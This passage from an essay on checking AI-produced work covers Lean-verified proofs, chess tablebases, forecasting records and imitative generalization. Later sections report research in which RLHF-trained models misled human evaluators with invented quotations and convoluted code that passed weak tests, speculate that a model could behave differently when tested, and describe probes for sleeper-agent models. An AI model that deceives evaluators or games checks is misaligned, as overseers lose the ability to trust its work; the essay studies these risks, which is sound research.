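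The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof and said they looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas. Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before they knew why. They still had to work out even the proof's overall plan. The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples was just as unreadable, but anyone could grasp its plan, which was to rule out every case.

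### What Lean checks

A Lean file states a theorem and its proof in a formal language. Lean's kernel, a small part of the program, checks that every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already checked. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts this rigid, literal checking with the statistical way that AI models work. The check requires no insight into the proof and no trust in the prover, because the kernel rejects any false step. None of the verifier models in the earlier experiments were sound in this way. This soundness requires the prover to spell out every step.

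The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people intended, a problem called the specification gap. Suppose a conference organiser wants proof that no speaker has to be in two places at once, and someone formalises this as "no speaker has two sessions with the same starting time". Lean will accept a valid proof of that statement even for a schedule in which a speaker's panel starts halfway through their keynote.

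In Mathlib, the Riemann hypothesis is the short statement that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even whole number, then the real part of s is 1/2. A textbook doesn't need the exception for 1, because the zeta function has no value there. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives the zeta function a meaningless value at 1, and a person has to confirm that excluding 1 doesn't change the hypothesis. They would also have to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function and every definition it depends on.

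The Lean and Mathlib communities checked four things, two of which concern this gap. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement. Community members then put it in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that the statement of Alpöge's theorem was identical to it. Dozens of people also compiled the proof, and several kernels written in different programming languages accepted it. A bug in one kernel is unlikely to appear in the others. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, though that proof relies on set theory.

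An author can also make Lean accept almost anything by adding it as an axiom. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo therefore listed the axioms the proof uses and found only Lean's three standard ones (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A separately written kernel also checked all 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend.

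Machine verification leaves people with far less to read. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, checking the translation of ten results that OpenAI released together requires reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages.

### Certificates that cover less than the paper

Some Lean proofs establish less than readers might assume. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Its counterexample relies on a deep theorem from number theory. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explains that the first formalization proved only that this theorem implies the counterexample. A complete formal proof also required formalizing the theorem itself, whose proof takes more than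 100 pages and draws on class field theory, a large body of work from the early twentieth century.

The Lean proof and the paper differed less for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Lance Fortnow notes on the Computational Complexity blog that OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound on the algorithm's running time than its paper does. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, but Lean has not checked the argument for the stronger one.

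Waiting for machine verification can also delay a result. When Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released several results about fluid equations in 2026, they held back another because its Lean verification had not finished. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October and that the company verified it with Lean just one day later.

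### What a line count measures

In February 2026, mathematicians and an AI system finished formalizing Maryna Viazovska's work on sphere packing in Lean (Science News, *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*). Much larger formalizations soon followed. Buzzard writes that formalizing the main part of class field theory seemed like a fantasy in 2025, and describes a project that produced 1.2 million lines of that formalization in three weeks.

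| Lean code | Lines |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | about 200,000 |
| Class field theory | 1.2 million |
| Mathlib | 2.3 million |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million |
| Riemann hypothesis, first version | 17 million |
| Riemann hypothesis, readable edition | about 300,000 |
| Riemann hypothesis, compact edition | about 76,000 |

Someone who spent ten seconds on each line and read eight hours a day, without a day off, would need about 16 years to finish the first Riemann proof and about 104 days to finish the readable edition.

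A Lean file can be very long even when specialists already understand the mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is more than 2, and specialists have understood Andrew Wiles's proof of it since the 1990s. Anthropic reports that Claude needed 11 days, 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines to formalize a proof. Much of the code fills in background that a specialist would take for granted. Claude worked through Prove2Me, which DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, describes as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs, so many agents can work on different branches at once.

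Buzzard had led a project to formalize the same theorem since 2024. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that Claude's version changes nothing about the mathematics, since he was already 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof was correct. Buzzard explains in *FLT*, also on Xena, that Claude formalized a 1995 account of the original proof, while his own project follows a more modern one. Claude's version therefore doesn't make the modern proof easier to follow. Buzzard's project includes a document that people can use to explore that proof, and he does not expect Anthropic to write one.

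The first Riemann proof was also padded. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* quotes Alpöge calling the code "full of garbage obviously". On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published the two shorter editions in the table, which prove the same theorems. The compact edition is less than half a per cent of the original length. The length of a model's first proof is therefore weak evidence of how long the shortest proof must be.

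### From two days to several decades

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis became readable within days. OpenAI announced it on a Monday, and by Wednesday, Fortnow reports, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. Both aimed for simplicity and didn't try to match OpenAI's bound, since any running time that grows slower than every exponential is enough to refute the hypothesis. The original proof was harder partly because it established a stronger result than most readers needed.

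By the same Wednesday, Bernardo Subercaseaux had noticed that the algorithm could be extended to other tasks. Extending a result is better evidence of understanding than repeating it. Less than four weeks after the announcement, the blogger Siggy, who has a doctorate in physics, outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was much harder to read. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, getting even slightly closer to the best solution than a standard method does is as hard as any problem in NP. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October 2026, along with hundreds of other proofs. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that it had a Lean certificate, but that apparently nobody had yet understood it or almost any of the others. Some of the others had no certificate.

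Aaronson quotes text messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and it relied on earlier work with no explanation of how it avoided the known obstacles to that work. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model Astra what one central component was supposed to guarantee, and Astra pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper.

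Better writing would fix those faults, but it might not make the proof's central code easier to understand. The proof uses a strange new code with a recursive construction unlike the ones specialists know. Moshkovitz thought a proof using a more natural code might exist. If it does, that other proof may have a short explanation. These were one expert's impressions on the first evening, so they are weak evidence of how long the proof remained hard to read.

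The Riemann proof became shorter within five days, but the edition written to be readable has about four times as many lines as the compact one. Rubinstein, working with Claude and two other AI systems, had also begun a guide in the style of ordinary number theory. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 numbered statements, none of which it proves outright. Lean had already checked a complete proof, so the gaps in this explanation cast no doubt on the theorem.

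People understood the fluid results sooner because the plan came from people. The Euler equations describe a fluid without friction, and the Navier–Stokes equations describe one with friction. Alpöge and Buckmaster showed that solutions of the Euler equations can "blow up", reaching infinite values in a finite time, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Quomodocumque's *Finite-time blowup* explains that the two took inspiration from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and used language models heavily to get the details right. On the night of the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao could already say that, in principle, the method did not seem far from working for Navier–Stokes too. In November, Tao wrote about new proofs that both equations can blow up with no outside force. These proofs also had computer-checkable versions.

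People sometimes simplify an AI's work before anyone else sees it. Aaronson wrote in November about a paper on minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network with the smallest total weight. Its three human authors credited AI with the main ideas and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

Long delays between checking a proof and understanding it are not new. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student in 1985 on Johan Håstad's handwritten proof of the switching lemma. He checked every step, as a Lean kernel does, but had no answer when his adviser asked for the intuition. He understood the lemma only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

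He gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, even after hearing its authors lecture on it. Irit Dinur found a much simpler proof more than a decade after the original. Mathematicians have had about a century to shorten the proofs of class field theory, but Buzzard says there are still no short ones. Some proofs may be long because of the rules they must follow, as with Haken's theorem about pigeonholes, but nobody has shown that this is why the proofs of class field theory are long.

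### Is an unexplained proof finished?

Tao proposed in 2026 that a proof is incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it. The mathematician David Bessis similarly worries that mathematics could fill up with results that are verified but unreadable. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Scientific American for *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the unit-distance proof was the only interesting result AI had so far produced on its own. His answer to the worry about unreadable results is that digesting them becomes the mathematician's job. Others say that correctness is enough for anyone who only wants to use a theorem.

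Tao's proposal concerns what counts as a finished proof, so someone could accept it and still believe that the Riemann hypothesis is true. It would be a bad rule for deciding what to believe. Fortnow had not checked the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis when he wrote that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false. If the proposal also governed belief, researchers would have had to keep treating the refuted hypothesis as open until someone could explain the refutation.

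As a rule about finished work, it would have affected the 2026 results very unevenly. It would hardly have delayed the unit-distance result, because OpenAI had sent the proof to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion paper. The Exponential Time refutation would have waited about two days, if O'Donnell's and Kintali's papers count as proper explanations. The spanning-tree paper would not have been delayed, because it came with its explanation. The rule would have held back the Unique Games proof, which nobody could explain when OpenAI published it. The Riemann proof would still have counted as incomplete on 22 November, when Rubinstein's guide had 13 gaps.

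It is less clear how the rule would apply to the Pythagorean triples proof. A mathematician can explain how the program split up the problem and why its checks are reliable, but not why the colouring fails at 7,825 in particular. The proof has been complete since 2016 if "properly explain" means explaining the method, but it may never be complete if the phrase means explaining why the number is 7,825, because there may be no reason simpler than the cases themselves.

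The case for requiring an explanation is strongest when people want to do more with a theorem than cite it. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two researchers who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, told AFP in *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), published by The Standard, that he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain their thinking. He said that people who solve a problem also share how they got there, which is often more valuable than the solution. A Lean file or a tidy proof may not record how the solver got there.

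Even people who only want to use a result may need someone to understand the proof. A certificate can confirm that the new algorithm beats every exponential running time for large enough formulas, but Dias and Lima had to work through OpenAI's proof to find that this guarantee may apply only to formulas too long to write down. An engineer who relied only on the formal statement might have expected a useful program.

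Alpöge's own case suggests that waiting to publish a proof until one understands it also has a drawback. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as presenting "a complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". If he had waited until he mastered it, Rubinstein and Sernau could not have started explaining and shortening the proof that week. Publishing early lets more people work on understanding a proof, and Litt's answer depends on that. But Impagliazzo was unsure how long people would keep doing this work. He expected AI to do most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain, "until next year, when AI progresses further".

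A journal or prize can withhold recognition from a proof while others use the result. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, but pays only after the solution has been published and mathematicians have come to accept it over at least two years. Anyone can use the theorem in the meantime. Applying Tao's standard to recognition seems better than banning reliance on proofs that nobody can yet explain, because it rewards explanation without discarding correct results.

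### The proofs that nobody has simplified

These examples are the results that specialists cared about most, so they are weak evidence that unreadable proofs generally become readable soon. Hundreds of studies relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved the unit-distance result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), but they had strong reasons to look at an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős.

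Fortnow counts 712 papers in OpenAI's release of 6 October. At two weeks each, specialists would need about 27 years of combined work to understand and rewrite them all. Most will presumably get much less attention than the Unique Games proof. AI can do some of the rewriting, and Fortnow finds Claude better at writing up proofs than the OpenAI model that found them. Rewriting is safe to try when a proof has a Lean certificate, because Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that researchers can automatically check whether a simplification has broken anything. For papers without a certificate, a smoother rewrite could introduce a new mistake or hide an old one.

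The successes are also a biased sample because people can simplify a proof only if a simpler one exists and they can find it. A list of simplified proofs therefore leaves out the proofs that would show whether some correct answers have no short explanation. The October release makes it possible to avoid this bias because all its papers appeared on the same day. Someone could draw 50 of them at random, whether or not anyone had heard of the results, and check after a year how many a specialist could explain without AI help.

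## Chess moves, forecasts and other answers that rest on experience

Even a Lean proof that runs to millions of lines is a chain of steps, but many correct answers have no such chain behind them. Kirchner and colleagues give recognising faces as an example of a limit to their method. To recognise a face, people rely on having seen it before.

After the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano hypothesized that there are broadly two ways to know something. One is to reason step by step, as in logic or calculation. The other is to learn from data and generalize to new cases. Debate is designed to check step-by-step reasoning.

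### What happens when people have to explain

Describing a face can make it harder to recognise. In a 1990 experiment, people watched a video of a simulated bank robbery. Those who then described the robber were 25% worse at picking the robber out of a line-up than those who listed US states and capitals instead. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in *Registered Replication Report*. People who described the robber straight after the video were 4% less likely to pick out the robber, and people who did so 20 minutes later were 16% less likely.

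Giving reasons may also make judgements of taste worse. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they chose their university major. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.55 for students who didn't explain their tastes and 0.11 for those who did, where 1 is perfect agreement.

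Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria. For example, a student can easily write that a jam is chunky, even if chunkiness had little to do with how much they enjoyed it. *The Fewer Reasons, the More You Like It!* describes a similar pattern when people chose between images. Those who explained their choices appeared to pay more attention to less important qualities.

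In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated how much each piece of information influenced them. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Thorsteinson and Withrow note in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?* (2009) that rating every piece of information did more harm than giving reasons. Wilson and Schooler suggest that considering many attributes makes the options look more alike.

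If the experts were right, these students are an example of the legibility tax. But agreement with trained tasters is an odd test of whether someone likes a jam. A better test, used in a study of posters, is how satisfied people are with their choice a few weeks later. According to *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses*, people told to deliberate were less satisfied than people who weren't.

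The jam study has other weaknesses. Most of the students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so their memory of each taste may have faded by the time they explained it. Five students in an early version wrote their reasons after tasting each jam, and their ratings agreed more closely with the experts', but five students are too few to support a firm conclusion. Students may also have adjusted their ratings to fit what they had just written.

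Later experiments on giving reasons had mixed results, and none of them repeated the jam tasting. Thorsteinson and Withrow had 153 students rate four apartments after reading 15 facts about each. Students who spent four minutes listing reasons gave ratings similar to everyone else's. Thorsteinson and Withrow also describe a 1999 study in which the right answers didn't depend on taste, because people were predicting the winners of basketball games. Those who thought about their reasons predicted worse than those who went with their gut.

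An experiment by McMackin and Slovic (2000), reported in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, offers a way to reconcile these findings. Reasoning explicitly made people's judgements worse on an intuitive task and better on an analytic one. This fits Barnes and Christiano's distinction and suggests that the loss of accuracy from demanding reasons depends on the kind of knowledge the answer comes from. However, in another experiment with almost 400 participants, people distracted from a decision chose no better than those who thought about it, so it doesn't follow that people should leave hard choices to the unconscious.

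In the robbery, jam and course experiments, people explained before they answered. If someone rates the jam first and explains afterwards, the explaining can't make the rating less accurate, just as Kim and Lee's translator can't make its solver less accurate. However, the explanation may then have little to do with the rating.

### A forced win in 549 moves

Some chess moves are certainly correct even though neither reasoning nor experience helps people understand them. An endgame tablebase covers every position with a given set of pieces and gives the result if both sides play perfectly. A program builds it by working backwards:

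1. It marks every position in which Black is checkmated.
2. It marks every position in which White can give checkmate at once.
3. It marks every position in which all of Black's moves lead to one that it marked in step 2.
4. It keeps alternating between White's moves and Black's until it can mark nothing more.

It does the same for Black's wins, and the remaining positions are draws. Complete tables for up to seven pieces have existed since 2018. The seven-piece tables cover about 424 trillion positions and take up 18.4 terabytes. In one of these positions, White needs 549 moves to force checkmate. (Tournament rules allow a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so many long wins are only theoretical.) The writer Tim Krabbé said of some shorter wins, of more than 200 moves, that a grandmaster understands them no better than a beginner does.

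A computer can check a tablebase by comparing each entry with the entries one move away. If a position has the label "White mates in 549", White must have a move after which every reply by Black leads to a position with a label of 548 or less. As with the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples, a simple program can check the table but no person could read it. A sceptic could also play Black against the table and lose every time, but that would test only the defences the sceptic thought of.

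No known explanation of the 549-move win is much shorter than the search, though one may exist. Some other endgames have short explanations. For example, a king and queen can force checkmate against a lone king within ten moves, and beginners learn a method for it. Modern chess programs gain very little from consulting tablebases, so their general skill must already be enough for most endgames that arise in practice.

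Skilled chess players can still misjudge a position. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that a player with only a knight could hold off two bishops with a particular defence. Tablebases later showed that the bishops generally win, although it can take 78 moves.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. It calculates ahead, but relies on experience to select which moves to examine. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could learn some of what it had learned.

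The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns associated with its plans and called these patterns concepts. They kept only concepts that contained something missing from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples. They then turned positions that illustrated each concept into puzzles and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, which is close to the top of world chess. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, each solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues give percentages, and the counts here assume equal numbers of puzzles in each phase:

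| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In a puzzle on this concept, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where Black would want to chase it away with a pawn, then retreated it to the natural square. The pawn's advance left a weakness near Black's king. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained what was wrong with Black's pawn. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

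The lesson consisted of examples and continuations without reasons, and the grandmaster supplied the explanation. So an expert can learn some of a program's opaque skill from examples and then put it into words. This helps less when the checker is far less skilled than the model. Schut and colleagues chose elite players partly because such players could generalize from chess positions without a verbal explanation of the ideas.

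The improvement is encouraging, but the study was small, and the fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle after the lesson. The study had no comparison group that skipped the lesson, so scores may have risen because the second set of puzzles was easier. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, since they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. Not every lesson worked. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about gaining space at the cost of a pawn, but missed AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle on the same concept. The results also don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable, because the researchers had already discarded concepts that another AI couldn't learn.

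### Trusting a record instead of a reason

Most players trust a chess program because it wins, whether or not anyone can explain its moves. Forecasters can also earn trust through their track record. A common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

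Suppose it rains on three days out of ten, and two people forecast the rain each morning:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30% every day | (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21 |
| Ben | 80% on the three wet days and one dry day, 10% on the other six | (3 × 0.2² + 0.8² + 6 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.082 |

Ben has the better score, even if all he can say is that his knee aches before rain.

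Forecasters also get the best expected score by being honest. If a forecaster thinks an event has probability q but says p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². This is lowest when p equals q, so exaggerating makes the expected score worse. There is no legibility tax, because the person keeping score doesn't need to understand the forecaster's reasoning and the forecaster doesn't have to explain it.

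AI forecasters have improved quickly by such measures. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on one leaderboard, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, a bot built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered the most questions, which is a harder comparison.

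Metaculus also compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions about events between January and May 2026. The two teams scored almost the same, whereas a year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points per question on Metaculus's scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion using the institute's benchmark.

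A good forecasting score doesn't show where the skill came from. *The copier line* examines 527 forecasters on ForecastBench who were shown a market price, which reflects how likely bettors think the event is. Of these, 442 scored worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it. Someone who copied the price would therefore have outscored most of them, but would have had nothing to copy on a question without a market.

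### When a record is not enough

Judging by track record takes many outcomes. Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is really 0.02 better than another's, about the gap between superforecasters and GPT-4.5 in 2025, and the difference on individual questions has a standard deviation of 0.15. The gap would reach twice its standard error after about 225 questions, which would take almost 19 years at one question a month. Some outcomes are never observed. If a hospital follows a model's advice not to operate on a patient, nobody finds out what the operation would have done.

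For a track record to be a good guide, future questions must also resemble past ones. The model that diagnoses pneumonia from a ward label could have an excellent record at its own hospital and be useless at the next. A chain of reasoning might have revealed the problem, but the model's score would show it only after the model had failed somewhere else.

The model must also behave the same way whether or not people are testing it. A forecasting contest offers some protection, since nobody knows the answers in advance, so the model can't have memorised them. But a model might recognise a contest and save its misleading answers for real decisions. Even within a contest, one bad answer barely changes the score. A forecast of 0% for an event that then happens adds only 0.001 to the average error over 1,000 questions.

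A track record is least informative about rare disasters. If an accident has a 0.1% chance of happening, a forecaster who calls it impossible will, on average, have a Brier score only 0.000001 worse than one who gives the exact probability. Success rates have the same problem, since a system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. For an irreversible decision, such as releasing an organism into the wild, the first failure may be the one that people needed the record to prevent. They could build a record on smaller, reversible decisions, but would then have to argue that the irreversible one is similar enough for the record to apply.

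### Checking what the model learned

Barnes and Christiano saw another possibility, which was to check what a model had learned from its data instead of checking each answer. The proposal is called imitative generalization, or "learning the prior". A model looks for a text, z, that describes what the data show, and people judge both how plausible z is and how well it would help them predict the known answers. The search looks for the z with the highest value of

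log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z),

where P(z) is the probability people give z before seeing the data, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability they would give the right answer yᵢ to question xᵢ if they believed z. People then use the chosen text to answer new questions, and a model learns to imitate them.

Suppose the pneumonia example has 100 X-rays from one hospital, half of them showing pneumonia. One text tells the reader to look for shadows on the lung, and following it gives the right answer for 95 X-rays. Another states that a certain ward label means pneumonia at any hospital, and following it gives the right answer for 98. If each text states its own accuracy, the label text makes the correct answers about 23,000 times more probable than the shadow text does, so training for accuracy alone would select it. But a doctor who considered the shadow text a million times more plausible before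 seeing the X-rays would still prefer it afterwards, by about 43 to 1.

With 200 X-rays and the same success rates, the label text would fit about 530 million times better, enough to outweigh the doctor's doubts. The search could then find a third text, which says that the label works at this hospital but that doctors elsewhere should look for shadows. This text fits the X-rays just as well as the label text, and the doctor finds it far more believable. No amount of data from one hospital can distinguish between the two, so the doctor has to judge what carries over to the next hospital.

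If this worked, people could check one text and then use it for any number of answers. But any skill that the text leaves out is lost, which is another legibility tax, and nobody can write down how to recognise a particular face. Examples could fill some of the gap, as they did for the grandmasters. A text that captured everything a large model had learned might be as long as a library, and people would need AI help to judge whether to believe it. If that help came from debate, a false claim in the text could be as hard to find as the flaws in the physics arguments.

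## Telling honest complexity from hidden flaws

In honest complexity, an answer is hard to check because the subject is hard, as with the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples. In strategic obfuscation, the difficulty is there because it hides flaws from a checker. Training that rewards convincing answers, right or wrong, can favour errors that people miss, even if nobody intended this. An author can also hide a flaw on purpose, as Kirchner and colleagues instructed their sneaky prover to do.

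If an answer is hard to check because it is honestly complex, the checker needs more time or better tools. If training made it hard to check, the developer can change the reward. Someone who hides a flaw on purpose will prepare for any test they know the checker uses.

### Training that makes mistakes more convincing

Most developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict people's ratings and the language model then learns to give answers the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two 7-billion-parameter models to test whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder to catch.

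In the first task, QuALITY, the model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picks one of two answers to a question and argues for it. In the second, APPS, it writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all of the benchmark's tests, 34 on average. The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to ChatbotArena, a website where people compare replies from two models. In a pilot of the programming task, evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests.

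They then recruited 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Wrong answers approved | Increase | All judgements that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
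| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 24.1 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, ChatbotArena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 23.5 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 18.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Wen and colleagues' summary gives the increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators approved about 60% more wrong answers in both cases. The approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF.

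The models hardly became more accurate after RLHF, but evaluators' overall approval of their answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. A developer who measured only approval would have reported an improvement, and spot checks might not have revealed the mistake, since developers can miss the same errors. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the higher approval wasn't due to less effort.

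### What changed in the arguments and programs

Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the mistake. Afterwards it argued consistently for the wrong answer, and its causal errors were subtler. It had always made up evidence, but now did so more believably. Asked about open-access publishing, it defended a wrong answer with an invented quotation full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. It also picked out real passages that seemed to support wrong answers, so looking up a quotation didn't always reveal the error.

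The incorrect programs had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, which are short, named pieces of code that each do one job. In one example, the program the model wrote before RLHF had a separate function for the main check, where an evaluator could easily find the bug. After RLHF, the model put everything into nested loops. This program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests for that problem, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

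Rewarding a model for passing two easy tests will make it better at passing such tests, so the programming result depends on how well that reward stands in for human feedback. Wen and colleagues found that the reward agreed with evaluators' verdicts almost as closely as the evaluators agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). Models they trained with true correctness as the reward became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem.

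A hard-to-follow solution doesn't prove that training has selected for hidden errors. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded one prover only for correctness, not for persuasion, and its solutions also became hard to read. A reader who sees only the finished answer can't tell which kind of training produced it.

The exact percentages are now mainly of historical interest, since current models are far stronger and many evaluators have AI help. In Zhang and colleagues' more recent experiments, the checker was a model, Haiku, which accepted a larger share of Sonnet's honest mistakes than of its deliberate lies. This fits the idea that unintended errors can be harder to catch, but the lies also covered easier questions.

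### A detector that looks for intent

If people can't find the errors, a detector might find them in the model's internal activity. Earlier researchers built one, called a probe, and tested it on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared in its instructions. They recorded the model's activity as it answered "yes" and "no" when asked whether it was a helpful AI, and used the difference between the two recordings to score its programs. The probe ranked a flawed program as more suspicious than a sound one 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

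Wen and colleagues improved the probe and tuned it extensively, but on their own programming model it did little better than guessing. This may be because the sleeper agent's activity differs when it writes bad code on purpose, whereas a model that has drifted towards convincing errors may process right and wrong answers in the same way. A probe's success at catching planted deception is therefore poor evidence that it will catch errors that arise by accident.

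### Bad loans among good ones

Sellers can deliberately hide flaws in financial products, and there is a mathematical argument that buyers can't detect them. A bank that sells loans usually knows more about them than its buyers do, so buyers worry about getting the "lemons", the loans most likely to default. One remedy is to pool many loans and sell a product that pays out unless unusually many of them default, so that a few lemons make little difference. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) showed that this protection can fail if the bank sells many products and chooses which loans go into each.

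In this invented example based on their model, a bank has 40,000 classes of loans, each with ten loans to similar borrowers. It creates 1,000 products, each with 400 loans from different classes. To keep the arithmetic simple, good loans default half the time. A product pays a fixed sum unless more than 230 of its loans default. Only the bank knows that 400 of the classes are lemons, whose loans always default.

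| | Lemons in each product | Chance that a product fails | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 products, loans placed at random | about 4 | 0.2% | 2 |
| 40 rigged products | 100 | 99% | 40 |
| The other 960 products | 0 | 0.1% | 1 |

The bank sells the same loans either way, but concentrating the lemons raises the number of failed products from 2 to 41. A product without lemons will have about 200 defaults, give or take 10, so 230 is a generous limit. With 100 lemons, the expected number is 250. In larger pools, the bank needs a smaller share of lemons, because chance variation grows more slowly than the pool. If each product had 10,000 loans and a limit of 5,150 defaults, 600 lemons (6%) would be enough.

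The buyer's problem can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for every product and every class, and a line joining a product to a class if the product contains a loan from that class. Random placement would put about 160 lines between the 40 rigged products and the 400 lemon classes, but the bank has put 4,000 there. This crowded part of the graph is called a planted dense subgraph. The buyer can see every dot and line but doesn't know which dots belong to it, and there are more than 10⁷¹ ways to choose 40 products out of 1,000.

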